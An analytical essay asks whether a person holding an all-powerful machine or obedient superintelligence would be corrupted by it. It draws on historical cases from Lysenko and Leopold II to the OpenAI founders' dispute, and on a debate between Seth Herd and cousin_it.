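Suppose the scientist decides, after careful thought, that the world would be better if she ran it. Yudkowsky explains in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* why she shouldn't put much trust in that conclusion. He describes people as running on "corrupted hardware", meaning brains that tend to make selfish acts look noble. If taking power would seem right to her whether or not it was, then the fact that it seems right is very weak evidence that it is.

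Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that taking charge would be best in one case out of twenty, and that she recognises 90% of those cases. If she were unbiased, she might wrongly conclude that she should take charge in 5% of the other cases. She would then be right about 49% of the times she reached that conclusion. If bias raised her error rate from 5% to 60%, she would be right only about 7% of the time, though she might feel just as sure.

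More thinking won't necessarily help, because she has to do it with the same brain. Yudkowsky imagines people insisting that it really would be better for them to be in charge, and doesn't just seem that way. So he proposes adopting a rule in advance against cheating to seize power, even when it would do the tribe good. He still thinks consequences determine whether an act is right, but he accepts the rule because he expects people who follow it to do less harm than people who trust their own judgement each time.

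The rule is sometimes wrong, because the person who refuses power would sometimes have used it best. This is close to Ajeya Cotra's worry about leaving power to worse people. The rule also assumes that people are biased in favor of helping themselves. Yudkowsky says that creatures who exaggerated the harm of helping themselves would need the opposite rule, and a timid scientist who dreads responsibility might be a little like them. She can't easily find out which way she is biased until she has had the power for a while.

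The scientist already has the machine and didn't cheat to get it, so her temptation would be to keep it, probably telling herself it was just until the world was ready. If she would find a good reason to keep control whatever the facts were, finding one shouldn't reassure her.

### Lysenko

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who gained state power over his scientific rivals. He claimed that chilling seeds before sowing would greatly increase harvests, and that plants would inherit the change. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that specialists advised the government to test the technique thoroughly, but in 1931 it ordered farms to start using it immediately. By 1935 the technique had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, and Lysenko blamed his enemies.

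In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences. The next year he and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the head of the government that Nikolai Vavilov, a leading geneticist who had earlier helped Lysenko, was making anti-Soviet statements. The authorities arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. In August 1948, at an academy meeting that Stalin had approved, Lysenko had genetics condemned as a false science. Thousands of people lost their jobs or were demoted.

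This fits Merton's account closely. Lysenko didn't have to convince other biologists, because he could appeal directly to officials who wanted good news about food. He promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare when farms normally got 700 or 800. Biologists would have dismissed that figure, but they no longer decided which claims in their field were accepted.

But Lysenko is a poor test of what power does to a disinterested scientist, because he doesn't seem to have been one. Borinskaya and colleagues say that he rejected statistics and reported imaginary successes during his rise. That looks more like a government desperate for quick results promoting a man who promised them than like power corrupting him. His power also depended on the country's leaders. Stalin reviewed his speech before the 1948 meeting, and in 1952 allowed a journal to publish criticism of him. Lysenko lost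 the government's support when Khrushchev fell in 1964. He needed a new promise after every failure, so fear may explain some of what he did.

Lysenko's case is better evidence about the people around a powerful scientist. Only 8 of the 56 speakers at the 1948 meeting defended genetics. When Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, three of the eight recanted at once, and the geneticist Joseph Rapoport was the only one who never did. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetics to breed a rust-resistant wheat, said he had relied on Lysenko's kind of biology. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who was president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly accepted Lysenko's ideas and wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful".

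The scientist with the machine could get the same kind of agreement without having anyone arrested, if people thought their food or medicine depended on her. She might not notice, because when her colleagues stopped objecting, she could easily think she had persuaded them.

Physicists had more protection. Party ideologists had planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but Borinskaya and colleagues say the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko, including Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zel'dovich, who had worked on the Soviet bomb. The state needed correct results from its physicists, so it had to let them use quantum physics and relativity. A holder whose machines already work has less reason to tolerate inconvenient experts.

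### Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer is a more hopeful case. He directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed and built the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he and three other physicists advised the American government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly against Japan, but added that scientists had no special competence to solve the political problems the bomb raised. Early in 1946 he helped to write the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it.

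So a scientist can build a decisive weapon for his own side and then argue within a year that his side should give up sole control of it, even if he never opposed the weapon. That is some evidence against the idea that building such a weapon makes a person want to keep it.

Oppenheimer's support for international control is weak evidence about the scientist with the machine, because he never controlled the bomb. The American government did, and in 1954 it took away his security clearance. He was asking other people to share their power, and the international authority might have given physicists like him more influence. Many physicists also expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb within a few years, which it did in 1949. The United States would therefore have been giving up an advantage it was going to lose anyway, while a holder with secure power would be giving up something that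 could last forever. Oppenheimer also didn't speak for all weapons scientists. Edward Teller, who had worked under him at Los Alamos, pressed for the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, several researchers and a businessman, argued about who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. They had started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AGI, but hadn't yet built it. Sam Altman, one of the founders, had written to Elon Musk that year that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars, and they were negotiating with Musk over a new for-profit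 company.

Musk's proposal appears in emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with him. He would appoint four directors, and he and the other founders would share three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and at sixteen he would have a quarter of the votes. But adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked new directors and kept him in control.

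A week later Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, and Greg Brockman, an engineer, sent Musk an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They said the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that. They didn't accuse him of lying, but they feared that as AGI came closer he would choose to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They had noticed that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he said he hated the job. Yudkowsky had much the same worry.

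Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. They also reminded him that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival company DeepMind. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough, and ended the discussions.

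Musk's side of the story may be more sympathetic than this suggests. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that he said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told a jury Musk had promised his control would be temporary but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish.

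The researchers' account of their own motives is more useful for judging the scientist. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk about control because they had let the hope of making money within two or three years drive their decisions. They had also been afraid of losing him as a partner, and had avoided thinking about what success would mean because it seemed arrogant to expect it. OpenAI says they came close to accepting his terms. They thought AGI might decide the future of the world, but they nearly stayed quiet because of money and embarrassment.

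By November, Brockman was writing in his journal that he and his colleagues wanted Musk out, and that they had a "great position of power" which could vanish quickly. He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the nonprofit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left, though it says that nobody lied to him and that the nonprofit stayed in charge of the new arm. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls the journal the most damaging evidence against the company at the trial. The Miami Herald reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

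Nobody in this dispute had AGI, so the documents can't show what absolute power does to people. But they show that researchers could see the danger of someone else controlling AGI while their own interests were distorting their judgement. Altman testified that the founders didn't think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). That principle would rule out a disinterested scientist as well as Musk.

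Sutskever and Brockman could refuse Musk's terms because he still needed people to build the technology. The scientist has already built hers, so she could ignore a colleague who sent her the same email.

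## Would a corrupt head of state become worse, or have less reason to do harm?

The head of state is the only one of the three who has ruled people, and he has ruled them badly. Some of that probably comes from his character. But some may come from what he had to do to stay in office, since a ruler who stops paying his generals may lose power within a year. With the machine, he wouldn't need generals. If need explains most of his conduct, he could do less harm even if his character didn't improve.

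### Why bad government can be good politics

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) outlined in the *Journal of Democracy*, explains rulers' conduct almost entirely by need. It assumes that all rulers want first to stay in office and then to control as much money as they can. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of joining the winning coalition, the smaller group whose support a ruler needs. That coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few generals and colonels in a military junta.

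A ruler can please his coalition with private goods, such as cash or well-paid jobs, or with public goods that everybody gets, such as clean water. Suppose a water system would cost $40 million and be worth $100 to each of a country's million adults. It is worth building, since the benefits add up to $100 million. But the ruler only has to please his coalition, and he could do that equally well by giving each member $100.

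| Backers he needs | Cost of $100 for each | Cost of the water system | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.1 million | $40 million | Cash |
| 100,000 | $10 million | $40 million | Cash |
| 400,000 | $40 million | $40 million | No difference |
| 500,000 | $50 million | $40 million | Water |

A ruler with a thousand backers could give each of them $10,000, a hundred times what the water is worth to them, and still have $30 million left to spend as he likes. His backers also have good reason to stay loyal. If a rival took over and chose a new thousand from the million adults, each old backer would have one chance in a thousand of being picked again. If only two thousand people were eligible, the chance would be one in two, and the ruler would have to pay his backers more to keep them. So rulers who can choose prefer a small coalition drawn from a large pool, according to *Leopold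 II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007), and a rigged election gives them one.

The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that its main tests mishandled control variables. Bueno de Mesquita's team accepted this, but maintained that the size of the coalition still predicts how much rulers provide for everyone. Coalition size is also hard to measure, and the 2007 paper uses a general score for democracy instead.

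The machine would cut both columns of costs in the table to almost nothing for the head of state. He would have no reason to buy backers because he wouldn't need any. He could also build the water system for almost nothing, so he would save almost nothing by leaving it out. The theory explains bad government by the cost of good government to the ruler, so it explains little about a ruler who can provide good government for free.

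That leaves the ruler's own taste. Bueno de Mesquita allows that a public-spirited autocrat can spend his spare money on good works, and gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples. But he thinks few autocrats are public-spirited, and that most of those few have had bad ideas about how to help, as Mao Zedong did. Most of the others looted. The head of state has certainly looted, but he could now get anything he wanted without looting.

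### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Very few people have governed two countries at once under different rules. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 until he died in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa.

In Belgium, Leopold II had to work with an elected parliament. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote when he came to the throne, but that was a lot for the time. He complained about the constitution and used every power it gave him, twice removing cabinets whose policies he disliked. During his reign Belgium industrialised quickly and workers gained the right to strike. In 1886 he backed a large programme of roads and railways to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

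In the Congo, Leopold needed only the Force Publique, a private army that also served as his police. Its men earned low wages and large commissions on the rubber they delivered. Leopold imposed rubber quotas on villagers, and his men beat, mutilated or killed those who fell short. Soldiers cut off hands to prove that they had killed rebels, and because they were rewarded for hands, they also took them from people who had not rebelled, including children. Edmund Morel, who helped to expose Leopold, noticed that the Congo exported large amounts of rubber and received almost nothing but weapons, and concluded that the rubber was probably produced by slaves. Estimates of the deaths run as high as ten million, but they are uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

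Bueno de Mesquita treats Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo as close to a natural experiment, because the same man ruled both. His upbringing, religion and temperament therefore can't explain the difference. Selection into office can't explain it either, since he inherited Belgium and acquired the Congo when he was already king. His agents were already committing atrocities in Africa in the year he backed public works for unemployed Belgians. The case shows that a ruler's decent government under constraint is a poor guide to what he will do without constraint.

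He concludes that the real Leopold was the one in the Congo, because there the king could choose how to rule. This is Robert Caro's idea that power reveals character. But Leopold still needed money in the Congo. He had put much of his fortune into it before rubber prices rose in the 1890s, and he wanted to recover what he had spent. The quotas, the commissions and the severed hands were all ways of making people collect rubber. An owner of the machine could make rubber, or anything the profits from it would buy, without workers.

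Racism might also explain the difference, since Leopold's Belgian subjects were white and his Congolese subjects were black. Bueno de Mesquita tests this by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but like Leopold he relied on a few supporters, stole on a vast scale and left most people poor. So a ruler doesn't have to be racist to plunder the Congo. But racism could still help explain why Leopold's rule was deadlier. By Bueno de Mesquita's own account, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. Mobutu also wasn't an independent case, because as a young man he had served in the Force Publique, by then the colonial army.

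Distance may also have mattered. Leopold never set foot in the Congo and knew it through letters and accounts. He might have been less willing to order a mutilation in Brussels, where he would have had to see it. The head of state could put himself at the same distance from anyone he chose.

Leopold II's good conduct in Belgium is also less impressive than it looks. Riots and strikes spread through the industrial districts in 1886, and parliament gave all adult men the vote in 1893 only after a general strike. This fits the theory well enough, because it suggests that the king and his ministers gave in when it was no longer safe to refuse.

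France is a more awkward case because it was a republic with a broad electorate, yet it let private companies in the neighbouring French Congo collect rubber by similar methods. The journalist Adam Hochschild reports in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that the population losses were probably comparable. The large coalition in Paris did nothing for people outside it. People seem to be protected when the ruler needs something from them in particular and they can refuse to give it.

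### Subjects a ruler can't replace

Around 1230, some Mongol nobles proposed clearing the farmers out of northern China and turning the land into pasture. According to the official Chinese history of the dynasty, an adviser named Yelü Chucai talked the ruler Ögedei out of it by telling him that the farmers, if they lived and paid taxes, would supply 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 pieces of silk and a great deal of grain every year. Ögedei let him try taxing them, and the taxes came in.

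The dependence argument generalises from cases like this one. Rulers have often spared people, whether or not they cared about them, because they wanted their taxes, crops and military service. If a machine supplies all of those, the ruler loses that reason to spare people.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler made the argument about governments. Most people in most states, he wrote, are workers, future workers or people raising future workers. A state with self-replicating machines wouldn't need their work, and with advanced AI it wouldn't need engineers, administrators or even leaders. It could then "prosper while discarding anyone". He pointed out that totalitarian governments killed millions of their citizens in the twentieth century, even though they still needed workers and mass killing was difficult to organise. The new technology would remove both obstacles.

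But a ruler who loses a reason to spare people doesn't necessarily gain a reason to kill them. Ögedei's nobles wanted the farmers' land for their horses, so the farmers were in the way. Someone who can make food in a factory has less use for farmland, and keeping a million people alive would take him about as little effort as getting rid of them. Drexler thought the outcome depended on whether the state exists to serve the people or the people exist to serve the state. The danger seems greatest where people are in the ruler's way or frighten him, for example because one of them might be building a second machine.

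Leopold's case also shows that being needed can be terrible. He needed Congolese labour, so his soldiers maimed people who withheld it. Sugar planters in the Caribbean needed labour too, and many worked slaves to death because they could buy more. Being needed protects people fairly well when they can leave, strike or vote, and when nobody can easily replace them. Otherwise it may only give the ruler a reason to keep them alive and working. The machine would remove that protection, but it would also end forced labour, because there would be no reason to enslave people for work the machine does better.

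The nearest thing to a test is a country that depends on oil. A few thousand engineers, often foreign, can produce most of the government's income, and the ruler hardly needs to tax anyone. Bueno de Mesquita reports that threatened rulers with plenty of natural resources are especially likely to shrink their coalitions, while rulers without them are more likely to share power. Mobutu, for example, could rely on copper and foreign aid. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, used data from 113 countries and found that states dependent on oil exports were less democratic than similar states without them. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a government more autocratic.

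Oil-rich rulers vary enormously in what they do for their people. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens pay no income tax and get free schools and hospitals, although the state runs mostly on foreign labour and could easily do without theirs. Migrant workers, whose labour the state can't do without, are treated much worse. This is nearly the opposite of what the dependence argument predicts. The ruling families may still want the citizens' loyalty, or they may regard citizens as their own people.

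Oil has made the family of Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, extremely rich since the 1990s, while most of the country has stayed poor. But his uncle and predecessor, Francisco Macías Nguema, was far worse. Macías killed or drove abroad perhaps a third of the population in the 1970s, before the country produced any oil.

Oil rulers still need buyers, soldiers and foreign allies, so none has been as independent as the machine's owner would be. But these cases suggest that a ruler who stops needing his people may neglect them or look after them quite well, and which he does seems to depend partly on him.

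### When autocrats die in office

If that's right, autocrats should differ from one another more than elected leaders do. This is hard to check by comparing leaders' records, because voters and plotters tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. A new leader may look good only because he took over at the bottom of a slump.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They excluded assassinations, which may well be a response to how the country is doing, and this left 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after it. They tested whether growth changed by more, in either direction, than it usually did in that country.

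Economic growth changed after leaders died. Samora Machel of Mozambique nationalised private land and fought a guerrilla war, and income per person shrank by 7.7% a year while he was in charge. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4% a year. Chinese growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Across all the deaths they studied, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader who was better than average by one standard deviation, a typical amount, added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

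Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect appeared only where there were no political parties, and there it was strong.

This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which all rulers want the same things and differ only in what they need. Both can be partly right, because a ruler who depends on a small coalition has money and decisions that nobody else controls, so his personality can have more influence on what he does. That influence would be greatest for the machine's owner.

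Jones and Olken also used these deaths to test Acton's maxim. If power steadily corrupts, economic growth should improve more when a leader dies after thirty years in power than after three. They found no such pattern, with or without accounting for how autocratic the government was. This is some evidence against a slow, general decline in leaders' conduct, but 57 deaths could easily be too few to detect a moderate one. The test also wouldn't detect corruption that sets in within a year or two. And growth is a poor measure of virtue, since an economy can boom under a ruler who tortures people.

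The development economist William Easterly thinks many people draw the wrong lesson from autocrats with fast-growing economies. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth, but they could distinguish very few of those contributions from chance. So leaders can matter a good deal in general, although nobody can say with much confidence which ones did.

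In an earlier paper, *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), Easterly argued that people also confuse the chance that a fast-growing country is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy grows fast. Suppose that nine of the world's ten fastest-growing countries are autocracies. If there are ninety autocracies, only one in ten of them is a success, and the other eighty-one get less attention. He also found that growth varies more within a single autocrat's time in office than between autocrats, which we wouldn't expect if the ruler's good intentions were driving it.

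Jones and Olken's method is the better test of whether rulers matter at all, because it doesn't rely on reputation. Easterly's warning applies to the hope that a particular ruler will turn out well. People who say an all-powerful owner might be another Lee Kuan Yew are thinking of one man from a long list of rulers.

### Meat in Ryazan and sparrows in China

Even a ruler who means well needs to know what is happening. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev badly wanted his country to overtake the United States in meat production. Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries to the state in one year, from about 50,000 tonnes to 150,000. Khrushchev praised the promise publicly, and after that Larionov could hardly take it back.

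To meet the target of 150,000 tonnes, officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took families' own animals, and bought meat in other regions. In December they announced they had delivered the full amount, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. The next year Ryazan promised 180,000 tonnes but delivered only about 30,000, because officials had slaughtered so much of the herd. Larionov killed himself in 1960.

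The figure of 150,000 tonnes was in a sense accurate, but Khrushchev could learn nothing from it about Ryazan's farms. He rewarded people for reaching a number, so they reached it, and everyone who knew how they had done it had a reason not to tell him.

Mao's campaign against sparrows went wrong a little differently. In 1958 he ordered the Chinese to wipe out four pests, and he included sparrows because they ate grain. Crowds banged pots and drums for hours so that the birds couldn't land, and many fell exhausted. Some Chinese biologists had warned that sparrows also eat insects, and insects then damaged the crops. In 2025 the economist Eyal Frank and colleagues estimated that the loss of the sparrows accounted for nearly a fifth of the fall in crop production during the famine that followed, and for almost two million deaths. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list in 1960.

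Few people would press the facts about sparrows on Mao once he had made up his mind, though nobody had hidden them. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, the crash programme of industrialisation and collective farming that was causing the famine. Mao had the letter circulated, denounced Peng and dismissed him. Officials elsewhere understood the danger of criticising Mao's policies and went on reporting splendid harvests while people starved.

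The machine would fix some of this. Its owner wouldn't need a party secretary to count the meat it made, and he could measure harvests from the air and find out how many sparrows there were. He would have a much harder time learning what people thought of him or his plans, since they'd have good reason to lie.

Both leaders were eventually corrected because they needed the food, and the machine would remove that need. Khrushchev found out about Ryazan because the meat didn't arrive the next year. An owner who could replace any lost crop would have less reason to find out why it had failed. He could also act before the harm was visible. Millions of people with pots took months to kill the sparrows, and some provinces did it less thoroughly than others. With enough machines, the owner could finish such a job in a day, before anyone had noticed the first caterpillars.

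### Owen and Davidson's hubris syndrome

Khrushchev's and Mao's mistakes might have come from bad information alone. But David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained in neurology, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson suspected that being in power for a long time also changes a person. In *Hubris syndrome* (2009), they studied a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and proposed that some had acquired a personality disorder by holding office.

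They listed fourteen signs, which Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, sets out in full. Nine of them also belong to known personality disorders:

- using power for self-glorification
- acting mainly to improve one's image
- caring too much about presentation
- a messianic way of talking
- excessive self-confidence
- contempt for others
- a belief that one answers only to history or God
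- loss of contact with reality
- incompetence from ignoring the details of policy

Owen and Davidson considered the other five signs unique to the syndrome: the leader confuses himself with the nation, speaks as "we", is certain that history or God will vindicate him, acts restlessly and impulsively, and is so sure a course is morally right that its cost and practicality don't seem to matter. A leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three of the fourteen signs, including one of these five. He must have developed them after gaining power, and they should fade once he loses it.

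David Lloyd George, who led Britain through the second half of the First World War, is one of the cases. Russell describes him as a gifted prime minister who valued conciliation highly during the war. By 1921 he was interfering in his ministers' work and running the government like a president, and he fell from power the next year.

Historians judged these leaders knowing how their careers ended, which makes the judgments less reliable. People praised Lloyd George's self-confidence in 1918 and saw arrogance in him in 1922, but some of that arrogance may have been the same self-confidence. People call a leader bold if he ignores his advisers and succeeds. If doctors look for hubris mainly in leaders who failed, they will find that hubris and failure occur together.

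Three signs out of fourteen is also a low bar. A politician who says "we", worries about how he looks on television and is too sure of himself would qualify, as long as he didn't do these things before.

Diagnosing people from biographies can sometimes work. *Retrospective diagnosis of a famous historical figure* argues that doctors diagnose the dead best when they only identify a pattern of symptoms, since most other diagnoses need laboratory tests. Owen and Davidson's syndrome is such a pattern. But identifying it depends on reports of the leader's behaviour from people who were often his enemies or hoped for a job.

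Even supporters of the idea admit that nobody has properly tested it. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, points out that leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to let psychiatrists examine them, so nobody knows whether two experts would reach the same diagnosis. Some researchers have measured speeches instead, and found that leaders thought to be hubristic came to say "we" more often relative to "I". This measure is objective, but a politician may also say "we" because he leads a coalition. Selten suggests following successful young politicians for years to see who changes. No one has yet done such a study, though it would provide the best evidence.

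Others object to calling it an illness at all. Russell quotes the psychiatrist Séamus MacSuibhne, who says "the problem of leaders growing out of control is a political one." Owen and Davidson partly agree. The Psychologist reports that the remedies they have most hope for are term limits and holding leaders accountable for what they do.

Selten thinks most leaders with the syndrome must have behaved well earlier, because someone who openly despised everybody would struggle to win an election. This argument is fair for prime ministers but much weaker for the head of state, who won office in a corrupt system by frightening people and may already have been contemptuous at twenty-five.

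Several of the signs would also no longer indicate hubris in anyone who owned the machine. A president who thinks he answers only to history is mistaken, because he answers to courts and voters, but the owner would be right to think so. He would be at least half right to say that his interests and the country's future were the same. He could become very hubristic without believing anything false about his own power, and if the syndrome does fade when a leader leaves office, he would never recover that way.

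### Which reasons for harm would remain

The head of state would lose his financial motive first. He sold contracts to get rich and to pay the people who kept him in power, and now he would need neither the money nor those people. He might keep stealing for a while out of habit, even though he could make whatever he stole.

His fear would fade more slowly. Many autocrats cling to office partly because they expect prison or worse if they leave, and he has committed crimes that a successor could punish. The machine would protect him from his generals and the courts, but not necessarily from a foreign laboratory working on another machine. Having survived by suspecting everyone, he may also keep imagining plots. Whether a secure ruler becomes milder is a separate question.

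Other motives for harm never depended on need. In November 1943, when Germany was desperately short of labour, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers around Lublin in two days. Its leaders feared revolts in the camps, but only ideology explains the wider policy of killing people whose work the war effort could have used. German factory managers and army officers sometimes raised practical objections, usually without success, and the machine would remove those objections by making the labour unnecessary.

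People sometimes take revenge on enemies who are no longer dangerous, or even alive. In 1661 the supporters of Charles II dug up Oliver Cromwell, who had been dead for more than two years, hanged the body and cut off its head. The head of state has many living enemies, and he would now be able to reach all of them.

Vanity seems to flourish when a ruler has easy money. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until 2006, renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and put up a gold statue of himself that turned to face the sun. That was mostly ridiculous, but in 2005 he also reportedly ordered the closure of every hospital outside the capital, and gas revenue let him ignore the people who lost them. A vain man with the machine might instead build a hospital in every village and put his face on it. Vanity can benefit other people as long as the owner wants their admiration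 and thinks hospitals will win it.

Cruelty is the hardest motive to estimate, because most rulers' cruelty also serves some other purpose. Léon Rom, an officer in Leopold's Force Publique, was said to have decorated the edge of his flower bed with more than twenty human heads. The killings might have frightened villagers into collecting rubber, but displaying the heads in his garden was his own idea. If the head of state is like Rom, the machine would take away his excuses for cruelty without making him less cruel.

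A corrupt head of state who could make almost anything would probably steal less and, if fear was behind most of his violence, he might also kill fewer people. But he could do far more harm for other reasons, because he would no longer run out of money, soldiers or people willing to obey. Whether he freed the critics already in his prisons would be an early clue to his motives. If he had locked them up because they might bring him down, he could release them once he was sure nobody could.

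## Would power without limits or rivals corrupt more, or less?

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, expects most people who gain secure power to act roughly like a ruler who frees his critics once they can no longer hurt him. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that "secure power probably purifies" the person who holds it. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) The essay came out of a debate on LessWrong with a writer called cousin_it, who expects almost the opposite. The two exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each revising his own to answer the other's arguments. They stopped after about ten rounds, when neither wanted to change anything more, and they still disagreed.

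Nobody else seems to have argued the question as directly or at such length as these two writers. Both imagine that one person, or a few, own a superintelligence that obeys them, but would rather that nobody built one, or that it followed human morality in general instead of somebody's orders.

### Why secure power might make people better

Herd accepts that powerful people have often been cruel and probably start out somewhat worse than average. But he thinks that fear, competition, scarcity and bad advice made past rulers worse, and that the technology's owner would be free of all four.

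The fear was reasonable. The Cambridge criminologist Manuel Eisner counted 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800, and about 15% of them were murdered. A king facing that risk might have a popular cousin killed to protect himself, even if he didn't dislike the man. Competition had a similar effect, since even a mild ruler had to tax and conscript his people to keep up with aggressive neighbours.

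When goods were scarce, treating others well could mean giving up wealth. Herd's main example is the last period of serfdom in Russia. He thinks the nobles were mostly selfish and only rarely sadistic, that freeing their serfs would have made them poor, and that some of the worst abuse came from nobles facing ruin. This is weak evidence, because Herd says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models. Still, the owner of the technology could free any number of serfs without becoming poorer.

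Rulers got bad advice because their officials were afraid to tell them the truth. Herd thinks mismanaged famines killed perhaps ten times as many people as rulers' malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted. But ignorance and malice are hard to separate. Mao was badly informed in late 1959 partly because he had just dismissed the minister who told him what was going wrong. Herd expects a superintelligence to tell its owner the truth, since it has no career or family to protect. An owner with only factories would have no such adviser, so this part of the argument applies only to the AI version of the technology.

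A holder with none of these problems would act on his own preferences, and Herd thinks nearly everybody wishes other people more good than harm. So most holders would start by treating people fairly well, and would improve over decades or centuries as they lived in safety, heard criticism and talked with an honest adviser. Herd allows that the ruler might make everyone celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour, but he thinks most people would rather be a great hero forever than a great villain, if both were equally easy.

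Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%. These are personal judgements, and he says his uncertainty is large. He didn't calculate them from any record of rulers, and no such record exists for secure power. The estimates are for the long run, and he thinks the first years or even centuries could be rough.

Some experiments support what he says about fear. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead reported in 2010 that student leaders who liked to dominate kept useful information from their own group and shut out its most skilled member when they might lose their position. Leaders mostly served the group when their position was safe. But the leaders in Bendahan's experiment were safe for all fifteen rounds, and most of those with extra power still took their followers' money. Safety alone doesn't seem to stop people from abusing power while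 they still want something that others have.

### Why it might make them worse

cousin_it starts from the observation that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler was more powerful and less accountable. His main case is Leopold II, who treated Belgians far better than Congolese, and he compares it to a department head who bullies the junior clerk but not the senior one. If treatment gets worse as the gap in power grows, the holder's subjects should expect the worst treatment in history, because the gap would be the largest.

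Herd answers that large gaps in power have always come with scarcity, as when Leopold wanted rubber. That is true, but it means history can't show that scarcity caused the harm, because no ruler has ever had complete power over people and wanted nothing from them.

People's treatment of animals may be a closer comparison. Humans have had secure power over most animals for a long time, and animals can't strike or vote. People treat many dogs and cats as family, and Herd mentions pets as a reason for optimism. But people also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. Herd's argument would attribute this to scarcity too, since kinder farming costs more and the machine could make meat without animals. However, people who could easily afford kinder meat often don't buy it, and how an animal lives depends heavily on whether people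 favour it.

cousin_it doubts that people would be the holder's favourites. Early American governments didn't need the labour of Native Americans, he points out, and drove them off their land. Herd replies that the holder wouldn't need the land either. But cousin_it asks why someone with land and resources to spare would spend them on humans, "with all our imperfections", when he could create other beings he liked better, or choose a few people and discard the rest. In this argument the danger comes from abundance itself, so making the holder richer doesn't help.

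Even an owner who wanted to do good could be dangerous. cousin_it imagines a well-meaning ruler who forces gay people into conversion therapy, or tries to mould everyone into a new kind of citizen as the Soviet government did.

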